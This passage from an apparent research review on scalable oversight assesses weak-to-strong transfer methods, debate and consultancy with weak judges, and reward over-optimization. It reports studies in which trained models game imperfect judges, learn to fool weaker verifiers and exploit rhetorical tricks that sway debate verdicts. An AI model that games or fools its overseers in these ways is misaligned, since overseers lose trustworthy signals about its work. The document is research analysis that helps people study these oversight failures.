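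I think the label "weak-to-strong" is misleading here. Llama 3 70B was already 21 points ahead of Zephyr before the search began, so its finishing ahead is not evidence about supervision. The relevant result is the 3.5 points it gained over working alone. Only the combined system has that gain, since the large model writes exactly as it did before once the small models are removed.

The search results show only that a weaker writing model can help choose among a stronger one's answers, at least when a more capable model taught it what to prefer. To study imperfect oversight, researchers could instead tune the small model on preferences from people who can't fully check the answers, then score the large model's output with a reliable test. That would show whether flawed preferences are still good enough for choosing between drafts.

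It still wouldn't show whether they are good enough for training. In a search, the large model writes its drafts without having learned anything about the guide, so a draft exploits the guide's mistakes only by chance. Generating more candidates makes such a draft more likely, and Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger steering can lead to over-optimization. Training the large model on the same score would increase the risk of the reward hacking described earlier.

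| Condition | Adding logits | Weak-to-strong search | Allspark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Varies: some guides learned from correct answers, while the Llama 2 chat guide learned partly from human feedback | Met for instructions: there is no answer key | Not met: correct answers supply the reward |
| 2. Weights change | Not met: the large model is frozen | Not met: the large model is frozen | Not met: the large model is frozen |
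| 3. Model better than overseer | Not tested: nobody compared the large model with the people who gave feedback | Not shown: GPT-4 supplied Zephyr's preferences | Not applicable: an automatic check replaces the overseer |
| 4. Open-ended output | Mostly met, but the GPT-3.5 test was multiple choice | Met | Partly met: the model reasons freely, but the tests score only the final answer |
| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Partly met in maths: there is a directly tuned model for comparison, but only a basic prompt | Not met for instructions: a GPT-4 model is the judge, and there is no strong ceiling | Partly met: the answers are checkable, but there is no strong ceiling |
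| 6. Human-like errors | Possibly met with the Llama 2 chat guide, though nobody measured the raters' errors | Not met: GPT-4 supplied Zephyr's preferences | Not met: the reward contains no overseer's errors |

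## Can a small model's training gains be passed on to a larger model?

Researchers can measure what a round of training changed in a small model and train a larger model on that change. The larger model usually improves and can outperform the small one. In the maths and code experiments, however, the small model had almost always learned from correct answers. Those results show that a weak model can pass on good supervision, but they don't show that a stronger model can overcome bad supervision.

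### Matching the change in a small model

Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), the 2024 method of Zhu and colleagues, starts with a small model before and after preference training. The log-probability ratio of this pair is the implicit reward described in the previous section. The large model then works through a fixed set of responses, and for each one it minimizes

[γ × log(large model now / large model at start) − log(small tuned / small untuned)]² / length

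With γ at 1, the large model learns to change its probability for each response by the same factor as the small model did. The main experiments set γ to 0.1, which makes the target change in log-probability ten times as large. If tuning doubled the small model's probability for a response, the large model should multiply its own by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

The responses don't have to be good, because the target is a change in probability. Training on only the rejected responses in a preference dataset raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 34.4% to 40.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts where a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4's.

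In the main test, the preferences came from UltraFeedback, a set of GPT-4 ratings also used to train Zephyr. Tuning on these preferences raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2's Arena-Hard score from 2.4% to 4.0%. Passing this change on to the 7B version raised its score from 39.7% to 49.6%, while running DPO on the 7B model with the same preferences left its score at 39.3%. The 7B model's accuracy on school maths stayed at about 78%.

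Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why a gain of 1.6 points in the small model became 9.9 points in the large one. Some of the increase probably comes from the low γ. In a test without a small model, they measured how DPO had changed a 7B model and trained a copy of the pre-DPO model on that change. The copy scored 10.9% with γ at 1, close to the DPO model's 11.2%, and 15.3% with γ at 0.1. Exaggerating a change can therefore help by itself, as it did in weight extrapolation. But the same 7B model reached 27.7% with the 1.5B pair, so exaggeration explains only part of the gain.

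### Scoring answers that the student writes

Direct-OPD, which Feng and colleagues published in July 2026, has the student write the answers it learns from. The name refers to on-policy distillation, in which a student writes an answer and then learns to match a teacher's probabilities at every token of it. Ordinary on-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's finished behaviour, which is a poor target if the teacher is the weaker model. Direct-OPD keeps the student's own answers but changes how it scores them:

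1. The student writes answers to a maths problem, each up to about 2,000 tokens long.
2. At each position, the method takes the student's 16 most likely next tokens and looks up their probabilities in the small model, before and after its reinforcement learning.
3. The reward for a token is log(probability after / probability before).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely, with more weight on those the student already favours.
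5. A KL penalty holds the student near its starting point.

Suppose that, partway through a solution, reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for "check" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered its probability for "therefore" from 0.8 to 0.5. The rewards are 1.10 and −0.47, so the student learns to check its work more often. The student can benefit even if the small model usually gets the check wrong. None of these steps depends on whether the student's final answer is correct.

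The most informative test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME. The student, R1-Distill-7B, already scored 56.7%. Its score fell to about 50%, roughly the small model's level, when it imitated the small model, but rose to 63.1% when it learned from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model. The same change also improved two other students.

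| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B initially scored slightly below the trained small model, so the 7B and 4B students are better evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the 4B student's gain on the 2024 contest equals about one and a half problems, although the scores are averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

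The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, not counting the small model's own training, which takes most of the compute. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. For the same number of steps, training the small model and transferring the change gave the 7B model a higher score than training it directly. With another pair of models, a change learned by a 1.7B model brought a 4B student to 63.5% on AIME 2025. This matched the score the student reached through its own reinforcement learning, which is the closest thing in the study to a strong ceiling.

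### When the small model's signal stops being useful

The derivation of the implicit reward assumes that the small model reached the best possible balance between reward and KL penalty. Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained their own small models. The log-probability ratio still measures what training changed, but it is not guaranteed to rank the student's answers by correctness.

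A higher implicit reward did not reliably go with higher accuracy. A student trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the small model's direction than one trained on answers of up to 2,000, but it averaged 45.6% on the two AIME contests, compared with 48.8% for the other student. Feng and colleagues suspect that late in a long answer, the small models are processing text unlike what they would write, where the ratio can be large but uninformative. A weak KL penalty causes a similar problem by letting the student drift towards text to which both small models assign low probability. The best penalty strength differed between pairs of models, so the researchers also built a controller that raises the penalty slightly when the average reward is positive and lowers it when the average is negative.

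They found these problems by tracking accuracy on the AIME contests used for the main results. Without an answer key, the student that moved further in the small model's direction might have looked better.

In *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to use the small model's training history to detect unreliable rewards. Suppose one token's log-probability rose by 0.5 in each half of training, while another's rose by 2 and then fell by 1. Both rose by 1 overall, so Direct-OPD gives them the same reward. Waypoint-OPD saves a checkpoint from the middle of training and compares the changes in the two halves across the student's likely next tokens. It shrinks the rewards at positions where the changes disagree and removes them where the changes point in opposite directions.

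This added about 2 points to Direct-OPD's average over seven maths benchmarks for students of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The small model had 4 billion parameters and scored 56.1% after reinforcement learning, much higher than the students' starting scores of 26% to 28%. Under these conditions, plain imitation already brought the students to between 51% and 56%, and Direct-OPD added only 1 to 5 points more. Hou and colleagues also chose which version of each student to keep based on its accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the seven benchmarks.

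### Three kinds of contrast

In W2S-OPD, the two small models don't have to be the same model before and after training. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build an artificial teacher from a better small model, a worse one and a frozen copy of the student:

teacher's logit = student's starting logit + α × (better small model's logit − worse small model's logit)

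The student writes its own answers and learns to match this teacher's probabilities. The researchers tried three contrasts with Qwen3-8B as the student.

| Better and worse small model | Where correct answers enter | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | They supply the small model's reward | 51.8 | 60.9 |
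| 4B and 0.6B | Nowhere in the transfer | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct hint and with a wrong hint | They supply the hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The largest gain by far came from reinforcement learning. The trained 4B model scored 48.8% on maths and 61.5% on code, well ahead of the untrained student, and the student reached 46.5% and 58.7% by imitating it. The student improved more when it learned from the difference between the 4B model before and after training, but the trained 4B model was again better at the task than the student.

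The contrast between the 4B and 0.6B models is more relevant to imperfect supervision, because both are weaker than the student and the transfer needs no answer key. Nearly half of the maths gain came from one of the four contests, where the score rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one reduced the average gain from 6.0 to 4.7 points, which fits the researchers' view that a wider gap between the two models gives a clearer direction. However, this contrast has no overseer and contains no judgments that could be mistaken. It works like the image generators that steer away from a worse model.

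It is also unclear how much of the maths gain required training. Yu and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. Their best 8B student scored 68.9% on AIME 2024. An untrained Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% in their study with thinking off, but 72.5% in the Direct-OPD experiments, apparently with thinking on. The studies also used different sampling settings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of what the small model learned may have been to reason at length, which the student could probably have done with thinking on. Without a score for the student in that mode, the jump from 17.0% to 51.8% is weak evidence of new ability.

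### Training towards what guidance already does

These methods are closely related to the decoding guidance in the previous section. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, make the connection explicit. Take log(after / before) as the reward for each token and add a KL penalty of strength β. By the derivation given earlier, the best possible student has

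probability = starting probability × (after / before)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to 1

When β is 1, this is the formula for emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. W2S-OPD's artificial teacher has the same form, with α in place of 1/β, and WSPO's target is the equivalent for whole responses. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same ratio to flow models, a type of generative model, without training the larger model.

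So training would ideally produce a large model that behaves on its own as it would with the small pair attached. Real students only approximate this, partly because the formula handles one token at a time and partly because a student may not be able to represent the whole change.

Yang and colleagues tested the connection with a 4B student and 1.7B small models. They used four checkpoints each from reinforcement learning on maths, code and instruction following. The frozen student's score under guidance broadly followed that of a student trained with Direct-OPD on the same pair. The main exception was the earliest code checkpoint, where guidance did much worse. Developers could therefore use guidance, which takes little compute, to compare small models before training a large one.

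Their own training method has the student write answers under guidance, keeps the ones that pass an automatic check, and fine-tunes the student on them. It also limits the small models' influence on unlikely tokens. If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is 1,000, even though neither small model is likely to write the token. The method ignores such increases unless at least one small model gives the token a probability of 0.0001 or more.

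On six maths benchmarks, this approach averaged 44.2%, against 41.4% for Direct-OPD and 42.3% for Waypoint-OPD. Training one student on maths, code and instructions together took 15 GPU-hours, compared with 108 for Direct-OPD. On three maths contests, a student trained on 2,623 correct solutions it had written under guidance scored 36.1%, while training on 3,467 correct solutions from a stronger 14B model gave 33.1%. This fits the earlier finding that students learn better from their own solutions than from another model's. But this approach uses correct answers twice, first to reward the small model and then to filter the student's training data.

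### Higher scores from collapsed answers

The instruction-following experiment shows that the small model's training can go wrong even with an automatic check. Between steps 200 and 400 of reinforcement learning, the 1.7B model's validation score rose, but its median answer on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, shrank from 152 words to 22. The share of answers shorter than five words grew from 8% to 40%, and the answers became much less varied.

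Such a check can miss things, as the multilingual model's did earlier. If someone asks for a description of Lisbon without commas, a one-word reply would pass a check for commas without describing the city. Yang and colleagues noticed the collapse and used the checkpoint from step 200, relying on their own judgment of the answers instead of the score.

The collapse happened in the small model. The researchers also trained a student from the step-400 checkpoint but report only its score, so we don't know whether its answers collapsed too. The formula suggests that they could, because it transfers unwanted changes along with useful ones, as weight extrapolation does. Suppose that after five words, the small model originally had a 1% chance of ending its answer, and training raised this to 40% while lowering the probability of every other token in proportion. With β at 1, a large model's chance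 of stopping there would rise from 2% to 57%.

### A weak carrier or a weak source?

In these experiments, "weak" describes the small model that passes on the training signal. The signal originally comes from whatever decided which of the small model's outputs to reward. In the maths and code experiments with reinforcement learning, that was an answer key or a set of tests.

Subtraction largely cancels anything the small model got wrong both before and after training, so the student can avoid the small model's limits. Errors in the source remain because they are part of what training changed. If human raters had consistently rewarded confident wrong answers, the tuned small model would be more likely to write them than the untuned one, and the student would receive a positive reward for doing the same.

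Passing training gains through a small model could reduce or worsen the effect of raters' mistakes. The small model might fail to learn the more complicated mistakes and so not pass them on. But it might also find it easier to learn that raters like long, confident answers than to learn which answers are right, and then it would pass on mostly that bias. We can't tell which is more likely from results with verifiable rewards.

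### Starting from human preferences

Some experiments do begin with human judgments. In one test, Zhu and colleagues tuned the 1.5B model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which crowd workers chose the better of two responses in a conversation. They then used WSPO to pass the change on to a 7B model. A judge model compared the results with responses the crowd workers preferred.

| Training of the 7B model | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Win rate, Qwen2.5-72B as judge |
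|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred responses | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, then DPO on human preferences | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| The same, then WSPO from the 1.5B model | 61.8% | 66.5% |

Training the 7B model on human preferences through a small model worked at least as well as training it on them directly. The advantage over DPO is modest, since the reported uncertainty under GPT-4o-mini is about 2.5 points either way. The 7B model had also imitated the crowd workers' preferred responses before the transfer, so the small model was not its only source of human feedback.

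In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used an even smaller model, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on some of the same crowd workers' choices, then used its implicit reward to pick the better response in each of the remaining pairs. They trained larger models on these picks with DPO. The larger models receive a label for each pair instead of the full log-probability ratio, but the supervision still passes from people through a small model to a larger one.

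For comparison, Tao and Li trained the same students on the original human choices for those pairs, and the two versions did about equally well. GPT-4 preferred each version in roughly half of the comparisons for all five students it assessed, and a separate reward model often gave higher scores to the version taught by the small model. Where the small model disagreed with the human choice, its choice was the better response nearly half the time. Many of the crowd workers' choices were evidently close calls or mistakes, which would explain why replacing them with a small model's choices did so little harm.

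These two studies come closest to testing a weak source, but they compare two ways of passing the same judgments to a large model and don't measure errors in those judgments. Their scores come from other models' preferences, which may share the crowd workers' biases. Most of the conversations also don't require raters to assess work beyond their abilities. The non-programmer's code ratings from the earlier example would make a harder test. Researchers could train one large model directly on the ratings, train another through a small carrier, and run the hidden tests on both models' programs. If the second model's programs passed more often, the carrier would have filtered out some of the rater's mistakes.

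| Condition | Maths and code | Chat, GPT-4 preferences | Chat, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Not met: correct answers train the small model or supply the hints. The 4B and 0.6B contrast is an exception, but it has no overseer | Met: there is no answer key | Met: there is no answer key |
| 2. Weights change | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Model better than overseer | Not applicable: an automatic check replaces the overseer | Not met: GPT-4 supplies the preferences for a 7B model | Not shown: nobody compared the students with the crowd workers |
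| 4. Open-ended output | Partly met: students write freely, but the tests score only correctness | Met | Met |
| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Partly met: answers are checkable and Direct-OPD has a directly trained model for comparison, but thinking mode is a missing baseline elsewhere | Not met: a model judges the answers, and there is no strong ceiling | Not met: models judge the answers, and the comparison is with training on the same human choices |
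| 6. Human-like errors | Not met: the reward contains no overseer's errors | Not met: GPT-4 supplies the preferences | Met: the raters are people, though the tasks are mostly ones they can assess |

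## Does an accurate weak judge show that weak judges can train strong models?

An accurate weak judge does not show that weak judges can train strong models, because accuracy measures how often the judge is right about the answers it sees, and training changes those answers. A judge can be right most of the time and still reward correct answers no more than wrong ones. Most experiments with weak judges don't use the verdicts to train a model, so they test something training would need but don't test the training itself.

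### Ways to consult a stronger model

Suppose a judge has to decide which of two answers to a chemistry question is correct. In direct answering, the judge picks one without help. The judge's accuracy in this setting is the baseline that any help from a stronger model has to improve on.

In consultancy, a stronger model argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues use consultancy to imitate RLHF in a bad case, where people can't tell correct output from incorrect.

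Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who would not have found a flaw alone might still recognize it when the opposing model points it out.

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater does this and the other must argue the opposite side. These open versions are closer to training, where a model comes up with its own answer.

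### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced each question to two answers. In three tasks, the questions were about a text that only the debaters and consultants could read. They could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. In five others, covering subjects such as school maths, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters and consultants. The questions in the ninth task included images, which the judge could also see.

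Gemini Pro 1.5 generated all the arguments in the main experiments, usually over three rounds. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference is statistically significant for the image questions. The researchers regard consultancy as a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time, and direct answering is harder to beat.

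| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden from judge | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden (text-only tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The middle two judges are the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the middle two judges a little or not at all when nothing was hidden from them.

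The better results with hidden texts may have little to do with argument. Every judge did best when it read the text itself, so debate was an inefficient way to pass on information. An earlier study of one of these tasks, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), is often cited as evidence for debate. Quanta Magazine reports that the study's model judges were right 76% of the time with persuasive debaters and 54% without a debate. But Kenton and colleagues point out that genuine quotations alone seemed to help judges in that study more than quotations combined with arguments.

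Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, and neither did having the debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues consider the second result mildly discouraging, because picking the most persuasive draft is a rough substitute for training a model to persuade.

They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made its own logical error, often even after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case.

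### When the model chooses its side

When allowed to choose which answer to argue for, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct one for 88% of the questions about hidden texts, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, it convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly.

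For training, the second pattern is preferable even if it lowers the judge's accuracy. What training needs is for right answers to earn more approval than wrong ones:

reward gap = share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

The three judges below are invented, but they all assess a model that is right 84% of the time.

| Judge | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Accuracy | Reward gap |
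|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0 points |
| Sometimes objects | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30 points |
| Mostly guesses | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The first judge is the most accurate, but it is useless for training because it gives every answer the same reward. Its 84% accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are right. The third judge is wrong on four answers in ten, but if its mistakes are random, training still favours right answers. High accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a useful training signal.

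### The answers a judge gets wrong

The reward gap can also mislead, because it too is an average over the model's current answers. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to maths problems and 50 are right. The judge approves 40 of the 50 right solutions and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so it is 80% accurate and the reward gap is 60 points.

Now suppose the ten wrong solutions that the judge approved all cite an impressive theorem that doesn't apply. Training makes approved solutions more likely, and at first most of those are right. But citing the theorem also gets approval on problems that the model can't solve. If the model learns to cite it every time, the judge could approve all 100 solutions when none of them is correct. Its accuracy would have fallen from 80% to zero even though the judge itself had not changed.

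Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a fixed judge's verdicts became less reliable as a model trained on them, and that debate slowed the decline.

Kenton and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that "we do not provide direct evidence regarding debate as a *training* protocol", and explain that they thought it sensible to first check how debate works without training. This order is reasonable because a judge who can't tell which of a model's ordinary answers are right is unlikely to do better once the model has been trained to persuade the judge.

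A good result without training is harder to interpret. In theory, debate should produce accurate supervision once the debaters have been trained to play the game well, but these debaters had only been prompted to play it. They had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at arguing for wrong answers. If so, they were easier to judge than a model trained to win would be.

Fabien Roger, who proposed *Open consultancy* in 2024, stated the same assumption explicitly. Roger argued that a model can safely choose its own side as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Roger noted in an Alignment Forum discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues that its results weren't meant to show how such a model would behave, and that finding out would probably require fine-tuning.

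A judge would be safer to train against if its chance of accepting any given false claim were limited, however the model argued for it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person could have such a guarantee. In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements chosen at random. If one of 20 requirements fails, each check has a 5% chance of finding it. After 60 checks, the chance of having missed it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Persuasive arguments from the model don't change that chance, as long as the organizer checks correctly. But few open-ended tasks can be divided into requirements that can be checked this way, and a debate judge's average accuracy provides no comparable guarantee.

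### As the capability gap widens

A judge might also do well with slightly stronger models and fail with much stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this by having many models play both judge and debater. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they estimated from a public leaderboard.

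On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at defeating the judge. The pattern was similar on two other tasks, and on a fourth neither the judge ratings nor the debater ratings changed much. Over the range tested, a judge's success depended mainly on its own ability, and stronger debaters did not make judging harder. This may be because both sides of a debate improve together. The result is encouraging, but here too the researchers only prompted the debaters and did not train them.

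Engels and colleagues also estimate that oversight by debate has a 51.7% chance of succeeding across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement. In the model, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. A judge who picks a side at random in a single debate is right 50% of the time, so the estimate gives little reason for confidence.

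General ability may be the wrong thing to compare. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the strong model defends its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model also says whether it agrees and why. The last column shows how much adding the second copy improved the judge's F1 score, averaged to give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

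| Strong model / judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

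The critic helped in the pair with the smallest gap and in the two with the largest, but not in the two in between. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points.) In all three successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge kept checking the answers itself. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy but in only 16–31% of those from debate, where it tended to summarize what the critic had said. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

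Where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This widened the reward gap between right and wrong answers, which is better evidence about training than a rise in overall accuracy would be. Elasky and colleagues still warn that training on better labels doesn't guarantee a better model. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing to the gain from the critic's first message.

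Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, for one pair of models, this format raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers think strong judges learn from the conflict itself, while weak judges find an agreed solution easier to check.

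### People as judges

Model judges are a convenient substitute for people, but they can respond differently to the same debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. The human judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose an answer before and after reading one debate.

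| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The model judges in the table were not given false beliefs, so their starting scores aren't comparable with people's, but the direction of change is still informative. Debate helped people and GPT-5.2, badly misled the small Gemma model, and probably didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, whose decline in score was not quite statistically significant.

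An accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Discarding unsure verdicts also helped. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of verdicts met that standard. As with the invented judges, even modest accuracy could be enough for training if people's remaining mistakes were random.

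In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

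Average accuracy could hide this bias completely. Because the experiment gave each side the tricks equally often, the correct verdicts gained when the truthful side used them would roughly cancel those lost when the other side did. Training would not preserve this balance, since a trick that wins regardless of the truth helps a model most when it doesn't know the answer.

The way Liu and colleagues made the debates also resembles training on a small scale. They rewrote each manipulated debate until it had swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. A few rewrites aimed at these model judges were enough to produce arguments that shifted people's verdicts. Reinforcement learning would involve far more variations, and the feedback would come from the same judge the model was being trained to persuade.

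### Weak judges against the six conditions

Elasky and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a training experiment, because the judge labels answers that the strong model wrote itself. The missing step is to train the model on those labels and then run the hidden tests.

| Condition | Kenton and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ground truth in training | Not applicable: there is no training | Not applicable: there is no training | Not applicable: there is no training |
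| 2. Weights change | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Model better than overseer | Met, except where Gemini Pro 1.5 judges itself | Met: the strong model solves more problems in every pair | Probably met for unfamiliar science; in the detective stories, the debaters mainly have more information |
| 4. Open-ended output | Not met: the arguments are free, but there are only two answers | Met: the model writes programs or fills in grids | Not met: there are only two answers |
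| 5. Reliable score, with both comparisons | Partly met: an answer key scores the judge, but there is no trained model to compare with a ceiling or prompted baseline | Partly met, for the same reason | Partly met, for the same reason |
| 6. Human-like errors | Not met: models do the judging | Not met: models do the judging | Met |

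## What happens when a generator is trained against an imperfect judge?

A generator trained against an imperfect judge often improves at first and then gets worse, while the judge's approval keeps rising. In the closest existing test of weak oversight, a model trained on a weaker model's verdicts became better at maths than its judge, then learned to fool it. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented the decline. Few of these experiments use the "weak-to-strong" label, but they are more directly relevant to imperfect oversight than most experiments that use it.

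### When the score rises and quality falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The relevant form here is over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the proxy reward (the score used in training) lowers the true reward.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

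The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting point. Measured from the starting model's level, the gold score closely followed

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

where best-of-n means that the generator writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement.

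Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning. The gold score is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at about 1.4 when the divergence is 7, and falls back to 1.0 at 25. At 55, the generator is no better than it was before training. A larger proxy has a smaller β. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to about 1.8 and moves it to a divergence of 20, so a better proxy allows more training and a better final model, but training past the peak still lowers the gold score.

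In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training early, and choosing when to stop would require the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator did not exploit a small proxy more than the original generator did, which is encouraging for weak oversight. When they switched to a generator with 6 billion parameters and kept the same proxy, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger generator gained less from training because it started out better. They compared only two sizes of generator.

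The proxies learned from labels that were correct by definition, so all the damage came from their copying the gold model's preferences imperfectly. Real overseers also make mistakes, which a proxy would reproduce even if it copied their preferences perfectly, so these curves show only part of the problem.

Random errors alone would not usually produce such a curve. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Responses with a proxy score of 4 then have an average true score of 2, because on average half of the proxy score is noise. Responses with a proxy score of 6 have an average true score of 3. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation, such as errors that become more common as the generator moves away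 from its usual output.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

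### More approval for wrong answers

People may still recognize a bad answer that a reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF could also make wrong answers harder for people to catch.

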